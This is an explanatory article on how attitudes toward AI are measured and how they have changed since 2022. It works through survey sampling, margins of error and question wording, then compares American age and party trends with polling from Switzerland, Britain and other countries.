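# Public and worker attitudes toward AI, and the social effects of AI in software and knowledge work

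## How are attitudes toward AI measured?

Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are what people believe and feel about it, and what they are willing to do with it or let others do with it. Pollsters and academics have studied them since the early 2010s, more often in the United States than anywhere else. Interest grew quickly once generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images on request, came into wide public use. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60% relied on surveys. Knowledge workers, whose main product is analysis, text, code, design or decisions, are of particular interest in this research because generative AI produces the same kinds of work.

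### What people were reacting to

People's answers to a poll about AI depend on what AI means to them at the time, and the tools have changed a great deal. Before late 2022, most people met AI as part of something else, such as a voice assistant or a phone that recognised faces. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, first asked about excitement and concern over AI in November 2021, it still explained the term, giving speech or picture recognition as its example.

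A trend line of developers' trust in AI from 2023 to 2026 mixes changes of opinion with changes in the tools. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the next two years, chat assistants became common at home and at work, and programmers took up code completion, in which a tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next few lines while the programmer types. The programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Coding agents followed in 2025 and 2026. A developer describes a task in words, and the agent reads the project, edits many files, runs the tests and returns a finished change. A developer who said they trusted AI in 2023 was trusting it with a few lines at a time, while the same answer in 2026 may mean trusting it with a whole task.

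### Five kinds of attitude

Researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The papers Biały and colleagues reviewed used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, though only about a tenth were specifically about trust. Five kinds of attitude matter for AI at work, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

General sentiment is a person's overall feeling about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question doesn't mention a specific product or employer, so people may base their answers on news stories as easily as on experience.

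Trust in output, meaning willingness to rely on what a tool produces, is much narrower. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) asked people how far they trusted the AI summary they had just seen to provide accurate information, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". It used a separate item to measure trust in AI's accuracy in general, since someone can find one answer convincing and still doubt the technology.

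Some surveys measure acceptance by asking whether AI should be used for a particular purpose. Between 2020 and 2024, the German opinion monitor MeMo:KI asked about a thousand Germans in each survey whether AI should be used in specific areas. Such a question might ask, "Should doctors use AI to help choose a patient's treatment?" People may approve of a use without wanting it for themselves. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites work by Horowitz and colleagues in which people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications than to support policies permitting them.

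The polling firm YouGov runs one of the few recurring American surveys on workers' fear for their own jobs. It asks working adults how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetime, and Our World in Data (2026) charts the answers from January 2021. Economists often prefer to ask workers to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they will lose their job within a stated period. This estimate, called a subjective job-loss probability, is easier to compare with what later happens than a degree of worry.

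Some survey questions ask what people expect AI to do to society as a whole. Pew, for example, asks whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British poll of May 2023 in which 64% of adults expected robotics and AI to cause net job losses, but only 14% worried about AI's effect on their current job. These answers are compatible, since 59% thought people would still do most of the work in their own job in 30 years' time. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that Britons fear for their own jobs. None of these figures measures what has happened to employment. Measuring that requires payroll and labour-market data.

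### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. American pollsters now mostly post invitations to randomly chosen home addresses and enrol the people who accept in a standing online panel. These panels meet the definition only approximately, because pollsters know the chance that an address receives an invitation but not the chance that whoever lives there will accept. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, often through online adverts or sites that pay for completed surveys.

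In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults in six samples, three opt-in and three from probability-based panels, and compared the answers with 28 figures from government surveys and records. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points on the 25 measures available, which is a serious problem for opt-in polls on AI and young workers. Pew blamed much of the error on "bogus respondents" who mostly answer "yes" to get through the survey. About 8% of opt-in participants said yes to at least ten of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1–2% on the probability panels. An opt-in poll with the question "Do you use AI at work?" could easily overstate use for this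 reason alone.

Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both probability and opt-in surveys. Pew's test gives their argument some support, because all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point. But the worst probability panel had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the best opt-in sample. Random selection still seems to produce more accurate surveys, at least of the general public.

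Research on AI rarely uses probability sampling. Among 112 studies that Dreksler, Law and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or other adjustments, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. Surveys of a single profession are usually opt-in too, because there is no complete list of, for example, software developers to sample from.

The other choice is whether to survey the same people again. In a repeated cross-section, pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. If the concerned share rises from 50% to 52%, perhaps 2% of people became concerned and no one else changed their mind, or perhaps 20% became concerned while 18% stopped being concerned. Only a matched cohort, in which the same people answer more than once, can show which happened. Pew's panel falls between these designs. Pew can survey members repeatedly,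 but it surveys only part of the panel at a time and people join and leave, so its published totals show how national opinion changed but not how individuals' opinions did.

### The margin of error

A probability sample has one great advantage: its sampling error can be calculated. For a share p (written as a fraction) among n respondents, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

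The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough that, if pollsters drew many samples in the same way, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. The margin is widest at 50%, so pollsters quote the margin at that share for a whole survey.

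Because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people. A sample of 1,000 American adults might include ten software developers, for whom the formula gives a margin of about 31 points, so general polls can't measure programmers' attitudes with any useful precision. Weighting, which adjusts a sample to match the population's age, education and other characteristics, widens the margin further. For the 3,488 people in Pew's June 2026 survey, the formula gives 1.7 points, while Pew reports 1.8.

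The margin of error for a change between two separate surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For two polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of 3.1 points, it is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or 4.4 points, and a smaller change could be chance. Pew's concerned share was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. If the earlier survey's margin was also about 1.8 points, the combined margin is 2.5, so that rise on its own is not evidence of growing concern. This rule assumes independent samples. If some of the same people answer both surveys, the true margin for the change is usually a little smaller. Comparing two answers within one poll needs a different rule, because anyone who picks one answer cannot pick the other. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* puts the margin for a candidate's lead at about twice the margin for each candidate's share.

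The margin of error covers only the error that comes from chance in drawing the sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), says the calculation applies only to probability samples and that a poll's total error can't be measured. In Pew's 2021 test, each sample had about 5,000 people, for which the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points, but the probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average. Most of that error must have come from who agreed to take part and how they answered.

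### What the wording does

Pollsters measure wording effects by splitting a sample at random and giving each half a different version of the question. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but support was 43% when Pew added the condition that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* also describes order effects. In one example, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the country's direction when asked just after a question about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when that question did not come first. Similarly, someone who has just answered three questions about layoffs may well give a gloomier view of AI in general.

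In surveys about AI, offering a middle answer has made the most visible difference to the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys, all with probability samples. In Pew's survey, 37% chose "equally concerned and excited" and 9% were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. The 9% and 34% aren't directly comparable, because the two surveys offered different choices and asked people to judge different things. Wording greatly changed the shares of positive and negative answers, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

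A survey summary can mislead by leaving out people in the middle. Dreksler, Law and colleagues give a British example in which 43% of respondents, the largest group, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would make the public look pessimistic by two to one.

Many people also have no settled view. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that around a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions when Pew offers it. Most researchers do not offer that option, and people without a view will then often pick an answer anyway. In one Ipsos poll, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a political candidate Ipsos had invented.

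Survey respondents interpret the word "AI" differently. One thinks of ChatGPT, another of a film robot, and a third of the software that rejected their job application, yet all three answer on the same scale. The evidence on how much the label matters is mixed. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found little difference when they substituted "robots" for "AI" in asking which applications used the technology. Dreksler and colleagues, reviewing later work, conclude that simple differences in terminology can produce very different responses, as can the time horizon, since a worker may feel their job is safe for five years but not for a lifetime. Comparisons over time therefore need identical wording, but two of the best-known survey series have changed theirs. Pew rewrote its question after 2021, and the programmers' site Stack Overflow changed the trust question in its annual developer survey.

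### What interviews and experiments add

Polls are good for measuring how many people hold a view, but poor for discovering views the pollster had not thought of. After the 2008 election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who answered in their own words, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list Pew offered to others, while only 8% of those who saw the list went outside it. In interviews, people can raise what matters to them, whether that is boredom, embarrassment or a manager who counts prompts. But a few dozen interviewees, usually picked by hand, cannot show how common anything is. People also tend to be less candid when an interviewer is present, which matters if the subject is a fear of being replaced or the secret use of a chatbot.

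Experiments test what causes attitudes to change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's views before and after they read a packet of text. Some packets described an AI system in human-like terms and others did not. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinion at all. Without that check, a finding of no effect would be hard to interpret.

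The same logic can reveal attitudes that few people would admit to a pollster, such as looking down on colleagues who use AI. If two randomly formed groups rate the same piece of work, and only one group learns that its maker used AI, any gap in the ratings comes from the disclosure. Random assignment means the comparison can be sound even in an opt-in sample, although the effect may be larger or smaller in the wider population. The weak point is realism, because rating a stranger's memo for a small payment is very different from working beside someone for five years.

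### AI SHARE, a record of earlier polling

Most of the questions pollsters asked before today's tools existed are scattered across journals, think-tank reports and press releases. The AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE), which the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University built with several other universities, gathers about 1,800 English-language questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. In the GovAI review, Dreksler and colleagues used it to describe researchers' methods. They drew their findings about public opinion from a separate reading of the literature, which they call non-systematic.

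The questions in the database covered a narrow range. Some 88% were about what people know or believe, 7% about what they do and 4% about what they feel. Only 11% offered a "don't know" option. About three-quarters covered only people in the Global North, and few studies sampled the workers most exposed to automation. Longitudinal work was even scarcer. Dreksler and her co-authors knew of no tracker of AI attitudes in the United States, where Pew's repeated question came closest.

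AI SHARE is useful mainly as a baseline because its latest questions date from ChatGPT's first full year, before coding agents were in wide use. Its co-creator Schiff still listed it as under development in 2026.

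## How has public opinion of AI changed since 2022?

Americans became much more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, and the national total has barely moved since. The main evidence is Pew Research Center's question about excitement and concern, which it has now put to American adults six times. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the dates and results of all six surveys, in percentages:

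| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

### The rise in 2023

Pew began its second survey twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern was only one point higher than a year earlier, so the launch did not immediately alarm people. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023), which covers that December 2022 survey, 26% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 59% a little and 15% nothing at all. Concern rose by 14 points over the next eight months, while chatbots were spreading. The share of people who were equally concerned and excited fell by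 10 points, and the share who were more excited fell by 5.

Chance alone could account for the latest rise, from 50% to 52%, because the margin for that change is about 2.5 points. The rise from 38% to 52% is another matter. Pew surveyed 11,004 people in December 2022 and, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 11,201 the following summer. The formula for a simple random sample gives each survey a margin of 0.9 points. Weighting makes the real margins somewhat wider, but even if it doubled them to about 1.9 points, the margin for the change would be

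√(1.9² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.7 points

The rise was five times as large. None of the year-to-year changes since 2023 passes the same test.

### Young and middle-aged adults moved in opposite directions

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break the Pew series down by age. These are the percentages in each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
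| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern among adults under 30 nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, from 29% to 55%, and their excitement fell from 19% to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern peaked at 59% in 2023 and has since fallen to 47%, which makes them the least worried group. In 2022 the youngest adults were 16 points less worried than the oldest, but the gap is now 4 points.

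The national total stayed flat because the changes among age groups cancelled out. Adults under 30 are roughly a fifth of the adult population, so the 13-point rise in their concern since 2023 added about 2.6 points to the total. People aged 50 to 64 are a little under a quarter, and their 12-point fall subtracted about 2.9 points. Concern in the other two age groups changed by only 2 or 3 points each.

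Some of the change within an age group comes from people moving into and out of it. A person of 50 in 2026 was 47 in 2023, when Pew would have counted them among the less worried 30-to-49s. About a fifth of the 2026 group came from that younger group (48%) and the rest from the older one (59%), so the figure would have been about 57% if nobody had changed their mind. Ageing therefore accounts for roughly 2 of the 12 points. The rise among adults under 30 also partly reflects people joining the group, since a third of those in it in 2026 were under 18 in 2022.

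Age groups also have wider margins of error than the full sample. If 500 of the 3,488 people in the June 2026 survey were under 30, their margin would be at least 4.4 points, and a change between two groups of that size would need to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. The changes since 2023 are well above 6 points, but the fall among people aged 50 to 64 in the latest year is only 5 points.

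Other questions also show young adults turning against AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have grown more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI in medicine would improve patients' health. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post that asked whether AI was good or bad for society, 65% of adults under 30 said bad, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

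### Democrats and Republicans changed places

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of Democrats. These figures count independents who lean towards a party as members of it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that by June 2025 the figures were 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats. Roser gives the June 2026 figures as 49% and 56%. Over three years, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, which is a second reason the total stayed flat.

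The obvious political explanation is President Trump's support for the industry. Citing the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats have since turned sharply against the companies while Republicans have warmed to them. The newspaper links the split to the new administration, which has favoured deregulation and building more infrastructure. That fits the recent rise in concern among Democrats. It is less clear whether it explains the fall in concern among Republicans, because Anderson and Bishop report no figures between 2023 and June 2025, and the fall could have started before Trump returned to office.

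The gap between the parties is wider on questions about harm. In the Ipsos poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society. In a September 2026 opt-in poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Why Gallup found two years of improvement

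The polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who said more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup describes 2023 to 2025 as two years of improving attitudes, but Pew's total fell only from 52% to 50% over the same period.

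Pew's and Gallup's results are more similar than they seem. Pew's concerned share was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, while Gallup's "more harm" share went from 40% to 39%. Both series also show young adults becoming more negative. Among adults under 30, Gallup's "more harm" share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If adults under 30 are a fifth of all adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by about 5 points between 2023 and 2026.

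The Gallup and Pew trends differ between 2023 and 2025, plausibly because the questions are worded differently. Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects, while Pew asks how they feel about its increasing use. Someone who had expected chatbots to do a lot of damage might have decided by 2025 that the harm and the good were about equal, and moved to Gallup's middle answer. The same person could still be uneasy about meeting AI in more places, and give Pew the same answer as before. Pollsters would have to ask the same people both questions more than once to confirm this.

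The 8-point rise in negative views of AI that Gallup measured in 2026, from 31% to 39%, is too large to be sampling error in surveys of this size (3,270 people in May 2026). But the 31% reading was unusually low, and Americans were just as negative in 2023, so the last two readings alone wrongly suggest that hostility has reached a new level.

### Where opinion stood in 2026

Roser compared five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania and Ipsos.

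| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup | May 4–11 | 3,270 | More harm, more good or equal | 39% | 9% |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | Concerned, excited or both equally | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% |
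| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

The negative share varies by 18 points across the five polls, and the positive share by 33. Quinnipiac and Ipsos, whose questions pushed people to choose a side, found far more positive answers than Pew or Gallup but only slightly more negative ones than Pew. The questions differ in other ways too, but this suggests many people who choose a middle answer would lean towards AI if pressed. Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to each positive one therefore exaggerates the hostility, and Ipsos's split of 57% negative to 42% positive is probably a better guide to which side undecided people would choose. Negative feeling is stronger, though. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

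Ipsos respondents were more positive about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on the country. Half said AI was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad.

Answers to questions about extreme risks depend heavily on wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser adds these and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a generous reading, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. When Ipsos asked a month later how high the risk of human extinction from AI was, 33% called it high.

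Results on the pace of development are much steadier. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast in an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The two pollsters used separate samples and their results were within a point of each other, which makes this one of the better-established findings about American opinion.

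### Switzerland and Britain

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. A survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the results to match the Swiss population. The second survey overlapped in time with the one in which Pew found its jump.

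The researchers first explained to everyone what they meant by AI. It was software that learns from data to make decisions or predictions, such as Alexa or the system in a self-driving car, and respondents were to disregard film robots. They then asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
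- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing applicants for a job interview
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Averaged over the seven cases, the share of answers that were "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%, and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.07% to 10.47%. "Rather unacceptable" hardly changed, so unfavourable answers overall rose from 47% to 52%. Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four or five of the seven cases (Baumann and colleagues give both counts). The share of answers that would leave the decision to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%, but two-thirds of answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI.

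Acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees, while those with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's did so only for loans.

None of the seven decisions requires a chatbot, and banks and insurers were already using statistical software for such purposes before 2022. Yet people became less willing to accept it. A likely explanation is that the arrival of generative AI also changed how people saw older kinds of AI. But two surveys 17 months apart can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events in between.

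There is less evidence on how British opinion has changed. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed surveys from the United States and Britain and found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative about AI and on how that was changing. Baumann and colleagues mention a British survey in which people saw more benefits than concerns, but it predates the AI boom and covered a wider range of uses, including virtual assistants. Comparing it with a later poll with different questions would not show that British opinion had become more negative.

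### What could explain the changes

Researchers and journalists have suggested several causes for the change in opinion, including news coverage, people's own experience of AI, distrust of AI companies and worry about the economy. The surveys above did not test these explanations. They show only which ones fit the timing of the change and the groups whose opinions changed.

News coverage could explain the jump in 2023. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled over the period Baumann and colleagues studied, and they suggest that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical, though they acknowledge that their study does not identify causes. Coverage is a less convincing explanation for what happened afterwards, when people in their fifties became calmer and people in their twenties became more alarmed. It could explain that split if the two groups saw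 very different news, but none of these surveys measured that.

National totals give little sign that people relax about AI as they get used to the tools, as the industry might have hoped. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, while more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that opinion worsened as use rose. But the people using AI more may not be the ones growing more worried. The Swiss researchers couldn't settle this either, because they asked about ChatGPT only in the second survey and had no earlier answers from the same people.

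Distrust of companies has moved in step with answers to Gallup's question about harm from AI. The share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% in one year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Distrust could be a cause of young adults' pessimism about AI or a result of it. The party figures don't easily fit a simple link between distrust and concern. Republicans' trust in businesses fell by 6 points in 2026, more than that of any other political group, while their concern in the Pew series went from 50% to 49%.

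Economic worry is the explanation for concern about AI with the most direct support, because people name it themselves. McClain and Park note that job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans gave for their concern in 2021. Since 2024, expectations of job losses have risen sharply among the young, along with their concern about AI. But over the same two years, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who expect job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while their concern about AI fell by 9 points. Expecting AI to cut jobs evidently doesn't determine how people feel about it, and older people may be thinking of other people's careers rather than their own.

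The public's idea of AI may also have changed, a possibility Baumann and colleagues raise. In December 2022 Pew still introduced AI with the example of speech and picture recognition, so part of the 14-point rise that followed could be a reaction to a different technology. Pew could test this cheaply by giving half of a future sample the 2022 description.

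## How do views differ between countries, and between the public and AI experts?

In several surveys, Americans are among the people most worried about AI, and people who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than the public. The size of these gaps varies between surveys, mainly because pollsters reached different kinds of people and asked different questions.

### The Ipsos AI Monitor

The Ipsos AI Monitor, an online survey by the polling company Ipsos, covered 32 countries in its 2026 edition. It asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. In an earlier edition with 30 countries, an average of 52% were excited and 53% nervous, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. At least 5% must therefore have felt both. Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were among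 the most excited countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans think AI's effect on society today is mixed, while 35% think it is negative and 10% positive. Most expect AI to hurt the job market and worsen online disinformation, and Americans are more pessimistic about both than people in most of the 32 countries surveyed. They are also the most likely to think AI will harm their national economy. People in Canada, Australia and Britain are similarly nervous and unexcited about AI. But American workers are less likely than people elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally.

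### Pew's survey of 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 25 countries to Pew's question about excitement and concern. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. The samples were nationally representative, and Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries. The last column shows the share who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, a question Pew asked Americans in a separate survey in March. All figures are percentages.

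| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country | Interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 | Online or phone |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 37 | Phone |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 65 | Mostly online |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 36 | Face to face |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 22 | Phone |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 64 | Phone |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 57 | Phone |
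| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 33 | Face to face |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 55 | Phone |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 53 | Phone |
| Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 50 | Face to face |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 47 | Phone |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 68 | Phone |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 56 | Phone |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 74 | Face to face |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 54 | Face to face |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 55 | Phone |
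| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 64 | Face to face |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 70 | Phone |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 41 | Phone |
| Turkey | 26 | 35 | 19 | 60 | Face to face |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 46 | Face to face |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 72 | Face to face |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 89 | Face to face |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 55 | Phone |

Israel and South Korea were the only countries Pew surveyed where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Across countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. These medians give each country equal weight regardless of population, so India counts no more than Greece.

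A later Pew survey of 37 countries, reported on September 17, 2026, found that more people expect AI to cause job loss than growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Five days later, Gallup published a survey, also of 37 countries, in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). These findings can both be true, because someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still expect it to put other people out of work. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also notes high levels of worry in Western countries, even though optimism outweighs concern overall.

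### How much of the gap comes from online panels?

In rich countries nearly everyone is online, so an online panel can resemble the population fairly well after weighting. In poorer countries, the people on a panel tend to be more urban, better educated and better off than the average adult, and weighting by age and gender doesn't bring in the people who are missing. In Kenya, 49% of adults told Pew's interviewers they had heard nothing at all about AI, as did 43% in Indonesia and 35% in India, and few of them would be on an online panel.

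The missing people also tend to be less enthusiastic. In about half of Pew's 25 countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned, and people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. The resulting error depends on two things:

error = (group's share of the panel − its share of the population) × difference in opinion

The divide was particularly wide in Greece, where about 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. If constant users were 40% of a country's adults but 80% of its survey panel, and opinion differed as much as in Greece, the panel would understate concern by about 13 percentage points (0.4 × 32).

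Pew's survey is a useful check because its samples in poorer countries include people who are offline. On average, 16% of people were mainly excited in both the nine middle-income countries and the 16 high-income countries. Concern averaged 32% in the middle-income group and 36% in the high-income group. Part of that difference comes from people who gave no answer, about a quarter of the sample in India. Among people who answered, the averages were 35% and 37%. Pew found more than twice as many people mainly concerned as mainly excited in Indonesia, where excitement was among the highest in the Ipsos survey.

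The comparison isn't exact, because Pew offered a middle answer and Ipsos did not, and Pew's 25 countries did not include Thailand, Malaysia or China. Still, sampling probably accounts for much of the extra excitement Ipsos finds in poorer countries.

It can't explain the large differences among rich countries, where concern ranged from 16% in South Korea and 29% in Germany to 50% in the United States. A small part of these differences may arise because people answer more candidly without an interviewer. Many people answered online in only two countries, the United States and Australia, and both were near the top for concern. But Italians, who answered by phone, were just as concerned as Americans.

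### Why are some countries more hopeful?

One explanation for the differences between countries is expected economic gains. In the 30-country survey, the countries most excited about AI tended to be those where people most expected it to help the economy. This is weak evidence of a cause, because both answers could come from the same general optimism about AI.

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared optimism about AI with salaries across 37 countries. They measured optimism using a 2025 University of Melbourne survey, in which 74% of Nigerians and 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans and 30% of Australians. The salary figures came from the online bank N26. Optimism tended to be lower where senior professionals earned more (a correlation of −0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1) and higher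 where junior professionals earned a larger multiple of the minimum wage (0.64).

Steele and Cruz suggest that people in poorer countries may see AI as an equaliser that lets less-skilled workers do work that once needed an expert. That would matter most where experts earn far more than everyone else. But the sampling problem could produce the same pattern. If the Melbourne survey reached too many educated people in poorer and more unequal countries, it would have overstated optimism there. Steele and Cruz adjusted for the share of each country's population with degrees, but that doesn't correct for a survey that reached too many of those people.

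They also raise the possibility that people in emerging economies think of AI as infrastructure that makes workers more capable, while people in rich countries think of it as a replacement for workers, though they call the reasons for national differences a matter of speculation. Consistent with this idea, people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs in Pew's 2026 survey (Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). But Americans are less likely than people elsewhere to expect to lose their own jobs to AI, so if they think of it as a replacement for workers, they mostly seem to mean other workers.

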